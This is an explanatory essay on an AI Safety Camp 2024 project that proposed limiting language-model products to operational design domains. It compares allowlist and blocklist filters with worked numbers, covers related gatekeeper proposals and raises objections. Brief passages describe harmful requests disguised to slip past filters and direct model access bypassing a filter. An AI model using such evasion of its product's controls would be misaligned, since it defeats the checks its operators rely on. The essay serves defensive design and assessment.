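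The muckrAIkers transcript is also the closest source for his view on emergence, the appearance of new abilities as models grow. He denies that the improvement in coding shows a general ability and still dismisses talk of AGI. In his account, Anthropic's engineers spent a great deal of money and effort on coding specifically. Coding suits that effort because a computer can test whether a program works, which gives the model a clear signal to learn from. Laboratory work is harder because a failed experiment may have no single cause that anyone can find.

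AI has since gone beyond the limit he drew at rote tasks. It has solved famous open problems in mathematics, and finding a proof that eluded experts for decades takes a great deal of thought. His explanation for the progress in coding has held up better, because a computer can check a formal proof much as it can test a program. Krawczuk returned to mathematics in the muckrAIkers episode "Pulling the Ladder Up on Math", where he set out to explain why mathematicians were upset and why it matters.

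## The AI Safety Camp project on limiting products to specified uses

### The ninth camp

The *AI Safety Camp* index page on the forum LessWrong lists a post from June 2018 about the first camp. The ninth edition ran online from 13 January to 28 April 2024 with 159 participants, compared with 251 in the first eight editions combined. Its two staff, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, explain in *Funding case AI Safety Camp* that they were working as volunteers because the money for salaries had run out. Funds have stayed tight since. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen asked donors for up to $300,000 and raised about $45,000, slightly more than he needed for 25 projects.

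Two people could run a camp of that size because the project leads did most of the work. According to *Apply to lead a project during the next virtual AI Safety Camp*, a lead needed some research experience, and one year of a doctorate was enough. Once teams had formed, each lead guided the research and changed the plan when something went wrong. The organisers hoped to pay $1,500 to each lead and $1,000 to each team member who wanted it, but they couldn't cover software or computing costs.

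Krawczuk's project on ODDs is the only one he is known to have led at the camp. In the call for applicants, *AI Safety Camp 2024*, Linsefors asked everyone for at least five hours a week. Over 15 weeks, Krawczuk and the four to six people he wanted would put in at least 375 to 525 hours in total. That equals about nine to thirteen weeks of full-time work for one person, which is very little for a project with five separate parts.

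The organisers had divided the 29 projects into two areas. Krawczuk's was one of four in Ellen's area, "To not build uncontrollable AI", which was for projects that would restrict companies from "recklessly scaling" their models. Ellen's reasons for wanting them differed from Krawczuk's. In *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI*, Ellen writes that nobody has found a way to control AI once it starts scaling itself, and calls the problem intractable. Krawczuk thought a catastrophic loss of control implausible. But Ellen also defines safety as limiting a system's potential for harm and objects to companies releasing "unscoped designs", views that someone can share whatever they think about AGI.

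### Where the ODD comes from

The idea of an operational design domain comes from automated driving. The engineering body SAE International defines it in J3016, its standard on levels of driving automation, as the conditions in which a system is designed to work. These can include place, time of day, weather and type of road. For example, a company might design a system only for motorways, in daylight, without heavy rain.

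Stating the conditions tells engineers what they have to test and makes them plan for when those conditions stop holding. Under the standard, a Level 4 car that reaches the edge of its ODD must bring itself to a safe state, such as a stop at the roadside, without relying on a person to take over. Only a Level 5 car, which can drive wherever a competent human could, has no such limits. A general-purpose chatbot is closer to Level 5, since its maker offers it for almost anything a user might type.

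The University of Warwick (2024) reports that road transport made the ODD a foundation of its safety work, and that aviation and shipping have since widely adopted it.

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who also co-authored the 2020 report on verifiable claims, applied the ODD to AI in general. Her *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) includes a section on an "AI Operational Design Domain". Trail of Bits, the security company that published her work, explains in *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023) that an ODD can better outline the hazards and harms a system might have.

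Khlaaf argues that nobody can properly assess the risks of a machine-learning model without a defined domain. An assessor who doesn't know whether a model will write adverts or advise patients can't list what could go wrong. She also thinks that methods from hardware safety fit AI badly, because they assume that parts fail at random. A spare pump helps if one pump in a thousand wears out early, but a second copy of a model that gives bad advice will tend to give the same bad advice. She criticises how AI developers use security practices such as red teaming and bug bounties, which she thinks can provide only "a veneer of safety". The 2020 report had recommended both practices, though as ways to support particular claims.

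Krawczuk may have got the idea from her report, which came out about eight months before he was recruiting his team, and the two had a publication in common. But the public summary of his project doesn't mention her, and engineers had been using ODDs for years. The camp told leads to cite anyone whose idea they borrowed, and in a later proposal template it asks for any person or piece of writing that was a major influence. If he did borrow the idea, he would probably have credited her in his full proposal.

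### Krawczuk's plan

The plan is known mainly from that summary. Another project lead wrote it, along with summaries of the other 28 projects, and warned that most of the leads had not yet reviewed them. The summary contains at least one slip, abbreviating "operational design domain" as "OOD", which machine-learning researchers use for "out-of-distribution", instead of "ODD".

An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the data a model was trained on, and outside the ODD if the designer didn't intend the product to handle it. A request for a love poem is outside the ODD of a shop's parcel assistant, but it isn't out-of-distribution, because the language model was trained on thousands of love poems, so software that only looks for unfamiliar inputs would let the request through.

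According to the summary, current alignment methods for language models work like a blocklist, which permits everything except what is named, so any bad behaviour that developers haven't found remains possible. An ODD works like an allowlist and permits only the listed uses. The comparison understates alignment training a little, because a model that has learned to refuse one recipe for poison will often refuse others that nobody listed. But developers can't easily tell how far these refusals generalize, whereas anyone can read a list of permitted uses.

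The project set out to build a proof of concept and to show that the approach was "hopefully feasible, economical and effective". Krawczuk advertised five roles, including a "mining researcher" and a "spec researcher". The mining researcher would look for use cases and divide the domain into slices. For a shop's parcel assistant (an invented example), these might be tracking a parcel, changing an address and asking for a refund. The spec researcher, with experience in a field where safety matters, would draft guidelines for describing such a domain and publish them for comment. The description of the refund slice might include the largest refund the assistant can grant and when it must transfer the customer to a person.

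A third researcher studies user access, including "know your customer" checks (like the ones a bank makes before it opens an account) and different levels of access for different users. For example, anyone might ask when the shop delivers, but only the customer who placed an order could change its address. A fourth role, open to more than one person, is to review recent work on high-assurance machine learning, meaning methods that give strong evidence that a system behaves as intended. The others would learn from this review which of their rules a product could enforce.

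The last researcher was to build the proof of concept. Krawczuk wanted someone who knew OpenAI's systems and could design the interfaces through which programs use a model. So he was probably planning to put software around an existing model, since a small team without a computing budget could hardly train its own. This software would check each request against the ODD, pass the permitted ones to the model, and perhaps check the answers too.

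The Lloyd's Register Foundation (2026) contrasts general-purpose systems, such as large language models, with narrow ones built for a defined purpose, such as detecting faults or fraud. Krawczuk's proposal falls between the two, since it would keep the general model and narrow only the product built on it. A company could then use one model for parcels and for algebra lessons, with a separate ODD for each.

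Related proposals differ mainly in how they would enforce the limits. "Policy-based access to powerful models", a project at the same camp, planned to use cryptography so that a model locked inside secure hardware would answer only requests that satisfied a policy. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a far more ambitious programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, in which a "gatekeeper" would keep an AI agent within the specifications for a given application, backed by mathematical guarantees. These guarantees need a mathematical model of the application, which is easier to imagine for a power grid than for a customer-service conversation.

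### What came of the project

The teams presented their findings in ten-minute talks on 27 and 28 April 2024. *AI Safety Camp final presentations*, the organisers' invitation, lists a first block of talks on stopping or pausing AI, where the project would have belonged. According to the invitation, some projects had changed since the original plans and a few had been cancelled. No team list, recorded talk, specification or code from Krawczuk's project has been found.

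After the camp, Ellen invited proposals for the next one. He wanted engineering projects that show how models are already unsafe, or that define a design scope within which engineers could make a model comprehensively safe, and he gave this project, on operational design domains, as an example. This suggests he still thought the idea was good. But he was describing a kind of project rather than a result, so his mention isn't evidence that the team built anything. A working prototype would have been the natural test of two of the project's three aims, "economical" and "effective". Without one, the case for the approach has to rest on argument and research about similar systems.

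### An allowlist and a blocklist compared

To illustrate the trade-off for a company with invented numbers, suppose the parcel assistant receives 1,000 requests, 900 inside its ODD and 100 outside. Of the 100 outside, 80 are harmless, such as a request for a poem, and 20 are harmful. An allowlist filter admits 95% of the requests inside the ODD and 2% of those outside. A blocklist blocks 15 of the 20 harmful requests and admits everything else.

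| Requests | Allowlist | Blocklist |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD, answered | 855 | 900 |
| Inside the ODD, wrongly refused | 45 | 0 |
| Outside the ODD and harmless, answered | about 1.6 | 80 |
| Outside the ODD and harmful, answered | about 0.4 | 5 |

The allowlist lets two outside requests through. If harmful requests are as likely to slip past as harmless ones, 0.4 of those two will be harmful on average, so the allowlist prevents 4.6 harmful answers that the blocklist would have allowed. But it also refuses 45 customers with proper questions, about ten for each harmful answer prevented. That trade-off is well worth making if the worst outcome is help with a weapon, but not if it is a rude joke about the postal service. A company could also run both filters. If the blocklist still caught three quarters of the harmful requests that got past the allowlist, only 0.1 would remain on average.

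The 2% figure is doubtful because people with harmful aims will disguise their requests, perhaps by asking how to pack a dangerous chemical so that the courier won't notice. If a quarter of the harmful requests got past the allowlist this way, it would let through five, as many as the blocklist does in the table. Disguises would work against the blocklist too, so the allowlist might well still let fewer through. But a test on ordinary customers' questions would be little help in judging how well either list stops disguised requests.

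*On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows that the risk from unfamiliar inputs depends on how many inputs a model processes as well as on how rare the unfamiliar ones are, and argues that an average can hide a rare event with serious consequences. In the example, the chance of at least one harmful answer from outside the ODD is about 33% after 1,000 requests and about 98% after 10,000, which a large shop might receive in a day. So a filter of this quality can make harmful answers much rarer, but a company couldn't honestly promise that there would be none.

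### Objections

A car can measure its speed and the rain on its windscreen, but language has no such clear boundaries. A customer might write that her parcel contains insulin, that it is two days late, and that she has none left. Her message is about both a parcel and a medical emergency. Part of the difficulty is foreseeing such cases. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, point out that an operating domain is based on what people understand about how conditions vary and where the limits lie. Engineers then use that description when they collect data, test the system and deploy it, so a case that nobody thought of can be missing from all three stages.

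One reply is to define the domain by what the product can do rather than by what people may talk about. A program can check exactly whether a refund is below £50 or an address belongs to the logged-in customer. If the assistant's powers are limited this precisely, the range of permitted topics can stay vague. This works well for a shop and less well for a tutor or an adviser, where the conversation is the whole product. The other reply is that an allowlist refuses any case its designers forgot, which is usually safer than guessing. The insulin message is an exception, because a refusal alone could do real harm. The product would need a safe fallback, such as passing the customer to a person at once.

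An allowlist also does little to prevent harm inside the domain. Most car crashes that an ODD fails to prevent would happen on roads where the car was supposed to be driving, and a parcel assistant can invent a refund policy while staying on topic. If 1% of its 855 permitted answers were harmful in such a way, that would be between eight and nine harmful answers, about 20 times the 0.4 from outside the domain. Similarly, *On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that errors on familiar kinds of input often accounted for most of the risk on popular image-recognition benchmarks. Conversations may differ from images, but the result is a good reason not to judge a product by its filter alone.

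Khlaaf's version of the ODD deals with this problem better than the allowlist does. For her, the main purpose of a domain is to let an assessor list the hazards and test for them. A company can thoroughly check a few hundred kinds of parcel question, including those about the refund policy, but it can't check every possible question. On this view, the refusals are useful mainly because they keep the product within the range somebody has tested.

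An allowlist also makes a model less generally useful, and general usefulness is what foundation-model companies sell. In the example, the allowlist blocks harmless requests from 78 people because they fall outside the ODD. A shop may not mind, since it never meant to provide free poems. Access levels could also give known users more freedom than anonymous ones. But a general assistant would need a list of permitted uses so long that it would hardly restrict anything, and a company that kept its list short could lose customers to one that didn't. Krawczuk's later proposal to make providers liable for harm would address part of this problem, because a company with a loosely restricted product would have to pay for the harm it caused.

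His own experience shows a difficulty with the approach. The task that impressed him in 2025 was making a viewer for an unlabelled file from a laboratory instrument, which few people would have thought to list in advance. A broad entry such as "write software for viewing laboratory data" would have covered it, but the broader the entries, the less an assessor can test.

An ODD limits a product, not the underlying model. Someone with direct access to the model could bypass the filter, and a company could keep training larger models while each of its products stayed within its limits. This matters more for Ellen's aims than for Krawczuk's. To slow the scaling that worries Ellen, a government would probably have to require an ODD for every use of a model, including the developer's own, and forbid any use for which nobody could define one.
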